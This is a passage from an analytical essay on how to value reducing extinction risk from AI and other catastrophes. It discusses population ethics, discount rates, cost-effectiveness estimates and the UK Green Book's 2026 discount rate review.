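f × r × (v ÷ r) = f × v

The value of cutting this century's risk by a given fraction doesn't depend on r, because a higher r means more risk to remove but less of a future to save. Halving this century's risk is worth half a century of welfare, whether the risk falls from 20% to 10% or from 2% to 1%. Even removing all of it is worth only one century of welfare.

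A fixed-size cut in this century's risk is worth less when the continuing risk, r, is high. A cut of one percentage point is worth 50 years if r is 2% but five years if r is 20%.

Thorstad checks whether more optimistic assumptions change the result. If centuries grow in value so that the tenth is worth ten times as much as the first, removing 10% of this century's risk is worth half a century at a 20% risk per century and 50 centuries at 0.2%. Faster growth widens the gap between these two gains. If people could instead cut the risk by 10% in every century, the gain at a 20% risk would be only five-ninths of a century.

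His argument is strong against its target, the claim that reducing existential risk has astronomical value. It does much less to show that later generations make little difference to an appraisal. At an extinction risk of 20% a century, humanity can expect to last about 450 more years. If people now alive have 40 years left on average, their lives make up less than a tenth of that future, assuming a steady population and equal weight for every year of life. Counting later generations as well would still multiply the benefit of preventing extinction by about 11.

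### A short period of danger

The best reply to Thorstad is that the danger may be temporary. The astronomer Carl Sagan called the present a time of perils, in which humanity has gained the power to destroy itself but has not yet learned to control that power. If people survive this period, they may be safe for a very long time.

Thorstad works out what this would mean. In the table, the risk is 20% a century during the dangerous period, and people remove a tenth of this century's risk. The entries show the gain in centuries of present welfare:

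| Risk per century afterwards | Danger lasts 2 centuries | 5 centuries | 10 centuries | 20 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 82 | 26.9 | 3.0 | 0.1 |

Without an end to the danger, the gain would be 0.1 centuries. It would be much larger only if the danger were short and the later risk very low. A patient with a 20% chance of dying on each day of a weekend, and little risk afterward, should do a great deal to survive the weekend, but surviving it would hardly matter if the same daily risk lasted for a year.

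Thorstad doubts that such safety is coming. He argues that if new technology makes the present dangerous, more powerful technology could make later centuries worse. He finds the hope that humanity will grow wiser too vague to justify expecting a huge fall in risk. He takes Leopold Aschenbrenner's model more seriously. In it, people spend more on safety as they get richer, because they have more to lose and extra consumption matters less to them. But the model treats consumption as the source of the danger, while the main worries concern technology. It also assumes that society divides its resources in the best possible way.

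New safety technology can also be dangerous. A system for deflecting asteroids away from Earth, for example, could be used to steer one towards it.

Thorstad sets aside the possibility that AI could end the danger, for instance by helping a single authority manage every other risk. This is a major omission for AI policy, since many people who fear advanced AI also expect it to transform everything that comes after. But a single authority might protect people from pandemics and war while taking away their control of the future, so low extinction risk would not by itself make v high.

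It isn't necessary to be confident in a short period of danger. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the danger lasts two centuries and the risk then falls to 0.1%, and a 90% chance that it stays at 20% forever. Removing a tenth of this century's risk is worth

0.1 × 16 + 0.9 × 0.1 ≈ 1.7 centuries

This is 17 times what the gain would be if the danger never ended. As with uncertain discount rates, the scenario in which the future keeps its value accounts for nearly all of the average. Thorstad is right that high risk now doesn't imply low risk later, but analysts can ignore the possibility of a safe future only if his reasons for doubt make it very unlikely.

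### *The Paradox of Doom*

Growiec and Prettner's claim that a greater threat of extinction weakens the incentive to prevent it resembles Thorstad's conclusion, but it rests on impatience.

Their model has a yearly probability of extinction M and a yearly probability of individual death m. Someone who cares only about herself counts next year's welfare at

(1 − M)(1 − m)

of this year's, so both kinds of death make her equally impatient. Someone who cares about a whole family line also considers new births, which occur at a rate b:

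(1 − M)(1 − m)(1 + b)

If births exactly replace deaths, (1 − m)(1 + b) equals 1 and only 1 − M remains.

It follows that ordinary investments become less attractive when M rises. The case for concluding the same about investments in safety is much weaker, because M is fixed in the model and nobody can spend money to lower it. Growiec and Prettner recognise an exception for people who believe that a measure will reduce the risk, since they could approve it and lower their estimate of M at the same time. That exception covers any safety programme that people expect to work.

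The hazard formula can test how far the paradox extends. The table sets ρ at 0.5% and gives the value of four projects in years of present welfare:

| Project | Hazard of 0.1% a year | 1% a year | 5% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| One extra year's worth of welfare, in 40 years | 0.79 | 0.55 | 0.11 |
| Remove the whole hazard now | 33 | 133 | 182 |
| Remove the whole hazard in 40 years | 26 | 73 | 20 |
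| Lower the hazard by 0.1 points now | 33 | 4.8 | 0.3 |

The first row fits the paradox, but removing the whole hazard at once becomes more valuable as the hazard rises. If removal takes 40 years, its value first rises and then falls, because when the hazard is very high people probably won't survive until removal is complete. The last row falls because, as Thorstad argues, a small fixed cut leaves most of a large hazard in place.

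This also explains why the same two economists, Growiec and Prettner, can find in *The Economics of p(doom)* that a planner would pay a great deal for safety. In that paper's model, the payment reduces the risk.

The paradox also probably doesn't explain low spending today. Growiec and Prettner observe that governments mostly act as if M were close to zero. If so, fear of extinction can't be making them impatient now. The effect could matter later if the public came to believe extinction was likely, but the paper contains no evidence on how people's saving or support for safety measures would change.

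## What the loss of future generations is worth

The hazard-rate calculations count every year of later human life as a gain. Philosophers who think nobody is harmed by never being born would reject this, but hardly anyone doubts that it would be bad to make people in 2226 miserable. AI could prevent future people from being born or make their lives miserable, so an appraisal has to assess the two outcomes separately.

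### Harming later people and preventing them

In *The Further Future*, Parfit (1983) describes a man who leaves a trap on his land, and ten years later it maims a five-year-old. The man is to blame, although the child did not exist when he left the trap. A company whose AI system leaves people in 2100 poor or powerless could wrong them in the same way.

Larger choices are harder to judge because they affect who will be born. Parfit imagines a community that chooses the riskier of two energy policies. People live somewhat better for two centuries, and then a catastrophe kills and injures thousands. By then the policy has changed who met whom and when they had children, so the victims would never have existed under the safer policy. If their lives were worth living, the choice was not worse for them. Parfit concluded that the deaths are no less bad for that reason. This seems right, and it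 lets an analyst compare how well people in 2226 live under two policies without asking whether they are the same people.

This comparison isn't possible for extinction, because one of the two futures has nobody in it. Schubert and colleagues adapted their survey from a thought experiment by Parfit. His original version compares peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. In a world of 8 billion, the first war would kill 7.92 billion people and the second would kill 80 million more. Parfit still thought the difference between the two wars was "very much greater" than the difference between peace and the first war, according to The New York Review of Books.

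Parfit's reason was the length of the future. *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?* (Alexandrie and Eden, 2023) quotes a passage in which he wrote that the Earth will remain habitable for at least another billion years, while civilisation began only a few thousand years ago. If this possible history were a day, he wrote, only a fraction of a second would have passed. To agree with Parfit, one has to believe that the survivors of the first war would rebuild and that it is a loss if later lives never begin.

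### Four views on one small island

Philosophers have proposed several ways to rank outcomes with different numbers of people. Suppose 10 people live on an island, and each will have a lifetime welfare of 60 if nothing goes wrong. A welfare of zero means the good and bad in a life balance out. A catastrophe would kill all 10 early, cutting their lifetime welfare to 40 each, and prevent the births of 90 later islanders.

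On the total view, the best outcome has the greatest sum of welfare. On the average view, it has the most welfare per person, counting everyone who ever lives. On the critical-level view, a new life improves the outcome only if its welfare is above a fixed level, which is 20 in this example. On a person-affecting view, one outcome can be worse than another only if it is worse for somebody, so it is no loss if the 90 never exist.

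In the table, n is the number of present people, d is their lifetime welfare if they die early, N is the number of later people, w is the welfare of each, and c is the critical level. The entries show what extinction removes beyond the harm to the 10 who die:

| View | Value removed | Later people at 50 | Later people at 30 | Later people at 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total | N × w | 4,500 | 2,700 | 900 |
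| Average | N × (w − d) ÷ (n + N) | 9 per person | −9 per person | −27 per person |
| Critical-level | N × (w − c) | 2,700 | 900 | −900 |
| Person-affecting | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A negative entry means the missing lives count as a gain. The early deaths are a loss of 10 × 20 = 200 on every view except the average view, where they lower the average by 2. If later islanders would have good lives at 50, the missing births are over 20 times as bad as the deaths on the total view and 13.5 times as bad on the critical-level view.

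### What each view has to accept

On the total view, more people can make up for a lower quality of life. The 90 islanders at 50 have a total of 4,500, but 4,600 islanders at 1 would have slightly more. Parfit, in *Overpopulation and the Quality of Life*, compares a population with a larger one whose members live less well, though still more than half as well. Repeating the step leads to an enormous population of people whose lives are barely worth living, which on the total view is the best of all. Parfit called this the Repugnant Conclusion.

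Some defenders of the total view accept that enough poor lives can be better than a smaller number of good ones, and say that we can't properly imagine such large numbers. A better reply, at least in the case of extinction, is that we rarely have to choose between a crowded future and a comfortable one. Someone who wouldn't trade 90 good lives for 4,600 poor ones can still think that losing both would be terrible.

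The average view can implausibly favor extinction when later lives would be good but a little worse than earlier ones. If later islanders would have a welfare of 30, extinction would raise the average from 33 to 40. Similarly, if a disease made everyone sterile and the country with the highest welfare produced only enough of the antidote for itself, the average view could count this as good news, even though nearly all of humanity's potential descendants would never be born.

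If the average includes everyone who has ever lived, later lives would probably raise it, because most people in history were poor and many died young. Alexandrie and Eden cite a result by Tarsney and Thomas (2020) that, when a large enough population is unaffected by our choices, the average view leads to the same recommendations in practice as a view that adds up welfare. Including past lives avoids the bad conclusion about extinction, but it oddly makes the case for continuing humanity depend partly on how happy the ancient Egyptians were.

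A critical level blocks the Repugnant Conclusion. With the level at 20, the 4,600 islanders at welfare level 1 count as a loss of 87,400. But subtracting 20 from each person's welfare also makes it bad to create some people who are glad to be alive. Adding 13 people at 10 has a value of −130, while adding one person who suffers terribly, at −100, has a value of −120, so creating the one who suffers would be better. The economists Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson worked out critical-level principles for populations spread over time in a 1995 paper. They could reply that every known view has some unwelcome result, and that a lower critical level makes this one rarer. A lower level also makes the view more like the total view. If later people live far above the critical level, the two views nearly agree about how bad extinction would be.

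Many people find the person-affecting view the most natural, because improving people's lives seems more important than creating more happy people. But the view implies that Parfit's risky energy policy is acceptable, since the policy is worse for nobody. Defenders can respond that when two policies lead to populations of the same size, we should compare them as if they consisted of the same people. The risky policy is then unacceptable, while the value of the missing islanders is still zero.

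Miserable lives are a harder case. If it is never bad to create a person, it isn't bad to create one whose whole life is agony. If creating miserable people is bad but creating happy people is merely neutral, extinction can seem better than survival, since any long future will contain some miserable people. Roberts (2025), in *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition*, calls the view that extinction would be better antinatalism and thinks that few theorists hold it. A person-affecting theorist can avoid antinatalism by letting happy lives cancel out miserable ones without adding up to a gain, but it is hard to see why happiness should have just enough value to do that and no more.

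The dispute isn't settled. Roberts's paper replies to the philosopher Jeff McMahan, who has tried to explain why extinction seems bad. She argues that even his two most compelling arguments, one of them about populating a distant planet, do not quite establish his conclusion.

*The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction* points out that a person-affecting view still counts billions of premature deaths. Some versions also count future people who will exist whatever we do. On those versions, a child born in 2035 who would die in a catastrophe in 2050 counts in full, but a child who would have been born in 2060 does not.

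### A modest number of future people

Jones includes future people in his model by adding a term W_F to the value of remaining life:

W_F = N_F × V_F

N_F is the effective number of future people, as a multiple of the present population, and V_F is the value of each of their lives. Jones sets N_F at 1 and V_F at twice the value of a 40-year-old's remaining life, because a newborn has about twice as long to live. Optimal spending then rises from 15.8% to 29.5% of GDP a year, and the remaining risk falls from 0.67% to 0.56%. The share of simulation runs in which optimal spending is zero falls from 33.1% to 15.0%.

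This is a very small future. If the population stays the same size and people live for 80 years, as many people will be born in the next 80 years as are alive today. Over a billion years, that adds up to more than 12 million times today's population. Jones also leaves out the possibility that successful AI would make later people richer and let them live longer, which would make each of their lives worth more.

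He gives no results for larger populations, but they follow from his equation. The last column of the table corrects the mismatch of units in his model by making people pay for all ten years of spending:

| Future people, in multiples of today's population | Best spending in Jones's model, % of GDP | With ten years of cost, % of GDP |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15.8 | 0 |
| 1 | 29.5 | 5 |
| 10 | 49 | 27 |
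| 100 | 68 | 49 |
| 1,000 | 83 | 68 |

With the units corrected, Jones's baseline assumptions, including the one about how effective spending is, justify no spending if only people alive today count, and 5% of GDP if future generations count too. Counting future people equal in number to about half of today's population is enough to justify the first dollar.

The bottom rows show how much spending a large future can justify. In Jones's original version, increasing the number of future populations from 10 to 1,000 raises the best budget from 49% to 83% of GDP, which lowers the remaining risk by only about 0.015 percentage points. The 49% budget already removes nearly all the avoidable risk, but so much is at stake that it is still worth paying to remove the rest.

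### What a year of future life costs

Another way to count later generations is to divide the cost of a safety measure by all the years of life it is expected to save. Jason Matheny made the best-known estimate of this kind in 2007, for a plan to detect and deflect asteroids over the next century. He put the cost at about $2.50 per year of life saved, according to the Lifeboat Foundation. The US Department of Health and Human Services values a year of life at about $611,000, over 200,000 times as much.

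Matheny had to assume how well an untested asteroid defence would work, and AI Impacts' *Costs of extinction risk mitigation* gives his figure as 50%. RealClearScience's *How Much Should We Spend to Avert Our Own Extinction?* (2020) quotes his conclusion that ordinary values of a statistical life would justify spending $16 billion to $32 billion a year on asteroid defence even if humanity were going to die out within a generation.

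Estimates like the $2.50 depend heavily on the assumed size of the future. Newberry (2021), in *How cost-effective are efforts to detect near-Earth-objects?*, updated Matheny's work by looking at the surveys that astronomers have actually carried out, at a cost of about $600 million. He assumed that finding a dangerous asteroid in advance gives people a 5% chance of averting the damage. His three results are:

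| What is at stake | Chance of impact in a century | Expected lives lost if it hits | Cost per life saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present people, asteroid of 1 to 10 km | 1 in 5,000 | 1.9 billion | $31,600 |
| A future on Earth, asteroid of 10 km or more | 1 in 1.5 million | 1 trillion | $18,000 |
| A future across the Solar System, asteroid of 10 km or more | 1 in 1.5 million | 10²⁵ | Far below one cent |

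In the two lower rows, a large asteroid has a 1% chance of killing everyone. These rows differ only in whether humanity's future would contain 10¹⁴ or 10²⁷ lives, and that assumption changes the cost per life by a factor of 10 trillion. The first two rows are surprisingly close, with protection from smaller asteroids costing less than twice as much per life even though there is no lost future to count, because smaller asteroids are much more likely to hit.

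Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017), in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, made a similar calculation for engineered pandemics. They assumed that $250 billion would remove 1% of the existential risk over a century, and that extinction would prevent 10¹⁶ years of life (8 billion people for 1.25 million years). Saving a year of life would then cost between 12.5 cents and $1,600, depending on the risk model. They concluded that reducing extinction risk is at least 100 times as cost-effective as ordinary biosecurity.

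If only present people count, and each has 40 years left to live, the stakes shrink by a factor of about 31,000. Saving a year of life then costs $3,900 on the most favourable estimate, still an excellent investment, and $50 million on the least favourable, a terrible one. Counting later generations therefore matters most for someone who thinks the risk is low or hard to reduce.

### Whether extinction stands out

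Parfit's ranking assumes that humanity would recover from anything short of extinction. Alexandrie and Eden test this with standard models of population growth. They assume for the sake of argument that having more good lives is better and that most lives will be lived far in the future.

They imagine governments that care only about present people and have already divided their spending so that the last dollar does equally well against every risk. A donor who cares equally about all generations should then look for risks with a high

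long-term value ratio = share of all present and future lives lost ÷ share of present lives lost

For extinction, the ratio is 100% ÷ 100% = 1. If half of humanity died and the population soon returned to its old path, the ratio would be close to zero, and preventing extinction would be the better use of money.

But recovery depends on how many children the survivors have. If social norms determine family size, a population that halves will stay half as large as it would otherwise have been, and the ratio is 1 for a catastrophe of any size. In that case, Parfit's 99% war would also destroy 99% of the future. Even on the total view, the step from peace to that war would be 99 times as bad as the step from the war to extinction.

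The population does recover in a Malthusian model, where natural resources limit its size. After a disaster, each survivor has more land and can support more children, so the population grows until the land is full again. Most economists think this model describes modern families poorly, since birth rates have fallen as people have become richer. It could become relevant again if AI made the economy grow so fast that it reached the limits of available energy or land.

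In a third model, by the economists Robert Barro and Gary Becker, parents choose between consumption and children. A labour shortage raises wages, so parents can afford more children but give up more income for the time they spend raising them. With Alexandrie and Eden's parameter values, the population partly recovers from losses below about 13%, while larger losses grow over time. The ratio is highest for a catastrophe that kills about 35% of people. Alexandrie and Eden caution that this result shows only that such cases are possible.

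Their more robust result concerns disasters that destroy people and capital in equal proportion. If a nuclear war kills half the population and destroys half the factories, wages and wealth per person stay the same. In standard economic models, survivors then have as many children as they would have had without the war, so the population stays at half the level it would otherwise have reached, and the ratio is again 1.

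"Willingness to Pay for AI Risk Reduction and the Value of Future Generations" gives an example of how money might buy such lasting effects. Saving a life with malaria nets costs about $5,000, and giving that person an average share of the world's capital costs about $40,000. If the resulting percentage increase in population lasts forever and the future holds 10²⁴ lives, $100 spent this way adds 275 billion future lives. The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill estimate that $100 spent on biosecurity adds 200 million.

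Alexandrie and Eden do not ask anyone to take these numbers literally, and there is a good reason not to. The calculation assumes both that the future holds 10²⁴ lives and that one more person alive today makes a lasting difference, and these assumptions probably conflict. A future that large almost certainly requires people to settle space. The available energy and matter would then probably limit the population, as in the Malthusian model, and one more person today would make no lasting difference.

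The assumption about governments is also doubtful. If they have neglected AI risk even when judged only by the interests of people alive today, AI safety may be good value whatever its ratio. A forum post about the 2025 version of the paper, *Is Extinction Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?*, adds that money spent on pandemic preparedness lowers the chance of mild, severe and extinction-level outbreaks at once, so nobody can buy protection against just one of them.

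Still, Alexandrie and Eden have shown that counting later generations doesn't automatically make extinction uniquely important. An AI disaster that killed a third of humanity might also permanently reduce the size of later generations. *Beyond Existential Risk*, from the research organisation Forethought, reaches a similar conclusion by arguing that values, institutions and distributions of power that become fixed this century could have effects that last just as long.

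### When the future outweighs everything

RealClearScience describes a calculation by the journalist Bryan Walsh. If every present and future life were worth just $50,000, extinction would cost $150 quintillion, and it would make sense to spend up to $750 trillion a year, more than nine times the world's annual output, to prevent an asteroid strike.

Part of the problem is the risk estimate. Spending $750 trillion to avoid a loss of $150 quintillion makes sense only if it removes a yearly risk of at least 1 in 200,000. Newberry's numbers imply a yearly risk of about 1 in 15 billion that a large asteroid kills everyone, which would justify spending $10 billion a year. But his larger estimate of 10²⁷ future lives would raise that amount above $3 sextillion, tens of millions of times the world's yearly output.

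For any danger, the amount worth spending is the value at stake multiplied by the cut in risk, so a large enough future can justify enormous spending on even a tiny cut. With 10²⁷ lives at stake, lowering the risk of extinction by one in a trillion saves an expected 10¹⁵ lives, over 100,000 times the number of people now alive. A planner who accepted this reasoning would sacrifice almost everyone alive today for that reduction. Shulman and Thornley object that voters would never accept such a policy, but even someone who cares deeply about later generations may suspect a mistake in the reasoning.

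One proposed limit is to bound the value of the future. Suppose that N more populations the size of today's are worth

B × (1 − e^(−N ÷ B))

present populations. If B is 10, one later population counts for 0.95, ten count for 6.3, and no number of them can count for more than 10. Lowering the risk by one in a trillion then saves the equivalent of less than a tenth of one life. In the corrected version of Jones's model, spending could never exceed 27% of GDP.

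Nobody knows how to choose the bound B, just as nobody could measure the value that Weitzman needed to bound his losses. A bound also means that, once the future is long enough, adding another million good years hardly matters, and the same is true of another million years of misery if the bound applies to suffering too.

A second approach is to distrust very small probabilities. The simplest rule is to ignore any chance below some threshold, such as one in a million. But if a thousand safety measures each lower the risk by one in 10 million, applying the rule to each one means ignoring them all, although together they lower the risk by one in 10,000. The threshold therefore has to apply to whole programmes, and it then has little effect on national AI policy. Shulman and Thornley's AI measures need to lower the risk by about one in 65,000 to be worthwhile for present Americans, which is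 well above one in a million. The rule also doesn't help if the risk reduction is above the threshold and the future is enormous.

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued in 2011 that people should not take such estimates literally, because the largest ones are usually the least reliable. For example, suppose that most charitable projects differ in effectiveness by a factor of about 10, while a speculative estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of 1,000. The estimate then deserves about a tenth of the weight on a logarithmic scale, so an estimate that a project is a billion times better than usual should lead us to expect it to be about eight times better.

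This correction is persuasive for claims about how much a dollar achieves. It applies less clearly to the size of the future, which depends on physics and on how long people survive. The correction can also shrink a good estimate too much if projects differ more than the analyst believes.

The third proposal starts from moral uncertainty. Someone who isn't sure which of the four views is right could average the values they imply, weighting each by the probability that the view is right. This isn't much of a limit. If a person gives the total view a probability of 1% and a person-affecting view 99%, with 10¹⁶ years of life at stake on the first and about 320 billion on the second, the total view still contributes over 300 times as much to the average. It also isn't clear how to compare the values, since the average view measures welfare per person and the others measure sums.

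Dividing the budget avoids both problems. A person who is 20% confident in the total view might spend 20% of the money according to that view and the rest according to the others. Most of the money could then go to measures that also protect people alive now, and some to refuges that mainly protect later generations. The shares depend on how finely one divides the views, and a strict supporter of any view would find splitting the budget wasteful. But under this method, assuming a larger future isn't enough to commit the whole budget to the total view.

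## What government appraisal rules say about distant effects

Government analysts rarely choose between these moral views themselves. Official guidance sets their discount rate, how far ahead they look and how they treat effects that have no price. Even before anyone estimates the risk from AI, these rules can largely determine how much later generations count.

### The Green Book

The Green Book is the British government's guide to appraising public spending, policy and regulation. Until 2003, HM Treasury set its discount rate by the return that money could earn in the private sector. It then switched to the Ramsey rule, with an extra term L for catastrophic risk. The edition of February 2026 used

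r = ρ + θg + L = 0.5% + (1 × 2%) + 1% = 3.5%

The first term is pure time preference and the second is the wealth effect. In HM Treasury's *Discounting* (2026), L is an allowance for unpredictable disruptions such as natural disasters, plus a small premium because most projects' benefits rise and fall with national income. The Treasury never divided the 1% into parts, so an analyst can't tell how much of it reflects the risk of human extinction.

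The discount rate falls to 3% after 30 years and 2.5% after 75, because nobody knows the future values of its parameters. Effects on health and life have a separate rate, which starts at 1.5% because it leaves out the wealth effect.

For projects that last more than 50 years, analysts repeat the calculation with ρ at zero. The Treasury added this test because Stern had concluded that pure time preference was indefensible when a policy takes a lot of wealth from later people and cannot be reversed. A benefit of £1 billion in 100 years is worth £51 million at the ordinary rates and £77 million with ρ at zero. The £26 million difference estimates how much later people lose because of pure time preference.

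A time limit matters more for extinction. Since 2018 the main calculation has stopped after 125 years, so it leaves out a person born in 2160. If an analyst entered every year of life that extinction would prevent, assuming a constant population and using the health discount rates, the whole human future would be worth about 60 years of the present population's life, however long humanity would otherwise have lasted. With a hazard rate of 0.1% a year and no pure time preference, it would be worth 1,000 years.

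### The 2026 review

Several groups complained about the Green Book's approach to discounting in 2025, and the Treasury asked Freeman and Groom for the independent review that they delivered on 30 June 2026. They recommend a rate of 3% for standard projects, which consists of a risk-free rate of 2% and a 1% premium for risk. The risk-free rate starts from an updated Ramsey rule:

0.5% + (1.25 × 1.5%) − 0.5% = 1.875%

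The last term is new. It lowers the rate because a war or a deep depression might leave later people much poorer than we are, which is a reason to set more aside for them. Freeman and Groom settle on 2% after comparing this result with the yield on inflation-linked government bonds, their own survey and other countries' guidance.

For projects that protect society against disasters, which they call social insurance, they recommend a premium of −0.5% instead of 1%. The table compares their two schedules with the Treasury's earlier ones:

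| Years from now | Green Book, February 2026 | Same, with ρ at zero | Health and life, February 2026 | Review: standard | Review: social insurance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–30 | 3.5% | 3% | 1.5% | 3% | 1.5% |
| 31–75 | 3% | 2.57% | 1.29% | 2.5% | 1% |
| 76–125 | 2.5% | 2.14% | 1.07% | 2.25% | 0.75% |
| Later | Outside the calculation | 1.71%, falling to 0.86% | Outside the calculation | Explicit welfare analysis | Explicit welfare analysis |
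| Value today of £1 due in 100 years | 5.1p | 7.7p | 28p | 7.8p | 34p |

Each rate applies only to the years in its row, so the value of a distant pound is a product of three factors:

- **Standard:** £1 ÷ (1.03³⁰ × 1.025⁴⁵ × 1.0225²⁵) ≈ 7.8p
- **Social insurance:** £1 ÷ (1.015³⁰ × 1.01⁴⁵ × 1.0075²⁵) ≈ 34p

The recommended standard rates value a pound in 2126 almost exactly as the Treasury's old test without pure time preference did. Freeman and Groom keep the rate of pure time preference (ρ) at 0.5%, but their other changes increase the weight given to effects a century away by about as much as removing ρ would have.

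They also keep L at 1% for standard projects, but now treat it purely as a premium for systematic risk, the tendency of a project's benefits to arrive when people are already well off. They include the chance that a project becomes obsolete in the estimate of its benefits, no longer count individual deaths, and account for disasters through the new −0.5% term and the premium.

As a result, the discount rate no longer contains a clear allowance for extinction. The risk of a disaster with survivors lowers the rate, because the survivors would need the money more, while the risk of extinction raises it, because nobody would be left to receive the money. This is an improvement for AI policy, because analysts now have to include the chance of survival in the benefits, where a safety programme can change it.

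The Treasury published its response to the review on 28 October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *HM Treasury Adds Green Book Discount Rate Review Response* (2026). The Chancellor, John Healey, confirmed the 3% rate in the Budget. University of York (2026) reported in November that ministers had accepted 15 of the review's 23 recommendations in full and five in part, and had promised to review the rate every five years. Freeman and Groom made separate recommendations on the social insurance rate, the future of the zero-time-preference test and the treatment of health, so accepting the 3% rate doesn't by itself settle those issues.

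### Would AI safety count as social insurance?

Freeman and Groom define social insurance projects as public measures that protect against severe risks to the whole of society and bring the most benefit when the economy is doing very badly. Their examples are pandemic preparedness, defences against the largest terrorist attacks and protection in wartime. A department would have to persuade the Treasury that each project qualifies.

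Such projects deserve a lower discount rate because their benefits come when people are poorer and each pound is worth more to them. Suppose a pandemic plan has a 10% chance of saving £100 million, but only if a pandemic has halved everyone's consumption. The expected benefit is £10 million. With θ at 1.25, though, a pound is worth 2^1.25, or about 2.4, times as much to people who consume half as much. The plan is therefore as good as one that brings £24 million to people at today's standard of living. Lowering the discount rate roughly corrects for this.

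Parts of an AI safety programme fit this pattern. If someone used AI to design a virus or shut down the power grid, the survivors would be poorer, and defences prepared in advance would help them when they most needed it.

Programmes to prevent extinction are harder to classify. They plainly reduce a severe risk to society, and without them consumption would fall to zero, the worst possible economic decline. But the people who benefit are those who survive because the programme worked, and they may live in an economy that AI has made unusually rich. An extra pound would then do less for them than it does for us, so the argument for a low rate fails. The same is true of disempowerment during a boom, when people lose control of the future while their incomes rise. Such programmes would therefore fit the review's wording about purpose, but might not qualify for the low rate under its economic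 reasoning.

Valuing lives adds another problem. Freeman and Groom would end the separate health rate, and suggest that the money value of health might rise by about 2% a year instead. Hayden Holmes, in York Health Economics Consortium's *The Social Discount Rate Shift*, points out that people can't save or trade health as they can money, which makes their preferences about its timing hard to measure. With the 2% rise, a death in 100 years counts for this much compared with a death today:

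| Schedule | Weight of a death in 100 years |
|---|---|
| Health rates, February 2026 | 28% |
| Review: standard rates, value of health rises 2% a year | 56% |
| Review: social insurance rates, value of health rises 2% a year | 246% |

The last row implies that one death in 2126 is as bad as two and a half deaths now, which hardly anyone would accept. It combines conflicting assumptions. The social insurance rate is low because people may be poor when the benefit arrives, while the value of health rises because they are expected to be rich. An analyst who uses the low rate should therefore use what people would pay for safety in the middle of a disaster, which is probably much less.

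For people now alive, the choice of discount schedule makes little difference. If the danger is ten years away, £1 of benefit is worth 74p at the standard rate of 3% and 86p at the social insurance rate of 1.5%. A programme that fails by a wide margin at 3% will usually fail at 1.5% too, unless most of its benefits are many decades away.

### Beyond 125 years

Freeman and Groom don't extend either schedule past 125 years, because small errors in the discount rate have huge effects over longer periods. Over 500 years, using 2% instead of 2.25% multiplies the present value of a benefit by 3.4, and nobody can estimate the rate to within a quarter of a percentage point.

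They recommend explicit welfare analysis instead, in which researchers model how well off people would be with and without the project and compare the two directly. Freeman and Groom recommend the same for transformational projects, including those that might change the whole economy's growth rate.

Advanced AI could do that within a few decades, and the standard schedule would then rest on the wrong growth rate. Suppose disempowerment made people's consumption fall by 1% a year for a century. With ρ at 0.5% and θ at 1.25, the Ramsey rule gives a rate of −0.75%, before any adjustment for risk. A pound in 2126 would be worth about £2.12 today, because the people who received it would be much poorer than we are. An appraisal that discounted their losses at 3% would reduce the value of those losses when the Ramsey rule would increase it.

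For these reasons, explicit welfare analysis suits AI risk better than either schedule. Extinction is far too large a change to value with a discount rate meant for marginal projects. But the analyst then has to decide whether and how to count people who would never be born. The total view and the person-affecting view give very different answers, and a government could hide the choice between them in a technical model as easily as in a discount rate.

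### Showing who gains and when

The review recommends that analysts stop testing the result at other discount rates, including the rate without pure time preference. Freeman and Groom argue that a present value should express the Treasury's single best view of social welfare. For projects that affect several generations, they want departments to publish the undiscounted benefits and costs over time, so that ministers can discuss fairness separately.

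Suppose a safety measure costs £500 million now and brings expected benefits of £400 million in 20 years and £4 billion in 100 years. At the recommended standard rates, the benefits are worth £221 million and £311 million today, so the measure passes by £32 million. Ministers can learn much more about who is affected from the undiscounted figures, which show that people today pay £500 million, people in 2046 gain £400 million, and people in 2126 gain £4 billion.

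The undiscounted figures don't show how much the result depends on pure time preference. Removing it, by subtracting 0.5 percentage points from every discount rate, would raise the measure's net benefit from £32 million to about £250 million. A minister who thinks later welfare counts equally would want to know that, and a department could calculate it in a few minutes. There is a good case for publishing both figures, since the review gives "0 or 0.5%" as the plausible values of ρ, the rate of pure time preference.

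Undiscounted monetary values can also mislead by giving distant deaths too much weight. If the value of preventing a death rises by 2% a year, preventing a death in 2126 is valued at more than seven times as much as preventing one today, only because people will be richer. For AI risk, a department should report the number of deaths and prevented births in each period as well as their value in pounds.

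### British rules for effects without a price

Value for money in a British appraisal depends on unpriced effects, risk and who gains or loses, as well as the effects that analysts can price, according to London Datastore's *The Green Book 2026 updates following the 2025 review*. Ministers can therefore approve a programme whose priced benefits are below its cost if they judge that the unpriced ones make up the difference. They have no formula for deciding how much weight to give the unpriced benefits.

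Freeman and Groom suggest a firmer method for things that money can't replace. The government first sets a target, and every other appraisal then has to use the cost of meeting it as the price. The Treasury already prices carbon in a similar way, and a working group has proposed the method for biodiversity.

Nobody has adopted such a price for AI risk, but suppose Parliament set a ceiling on the yearly risk of an AI catastrophe, and the most expensive measure needed to stay below it cost £2 billion for each 0.01 percentage points of risk removed. An appraisal would then add £200 million to the cost of a policy that raised the risk by 0.001 percentage points. Setting the ceiling would require a moral judgement, but no one would have to put a value on humanity's future. The price would be only as reliable as the estimates of how much each measure lowers the risk.

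For irreversible losses, such as the extinction of a species, Freeman and Groom prefer real options analysis, which puts a value on keeping a choice open. Suppose a government must decide whether to allow a powerful AI system. There is a 90% chance that it is safe and brings a benefit of 20, and a 10% chance that it causes an irreversible loss of 100. The units don't matter. Allowing it now has an expected value of

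0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 100 = 8

so it beats a permanent ban. But if a year of tests would reveal whether the system is safe, and the delay would cut its benefit to 19, the government could wait and allow only a safe system:

0.9 × 19 = 17.1

Waiting is worth more than twice as much, and an appraisal that compares only approval and prohibition would leave it out. The advantage shrinks if the tests are unreliable. If they detected only half of the dangerous systems and never failed a safe one, waiting would be worth 12.1.

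### Circular A-4 in the United States

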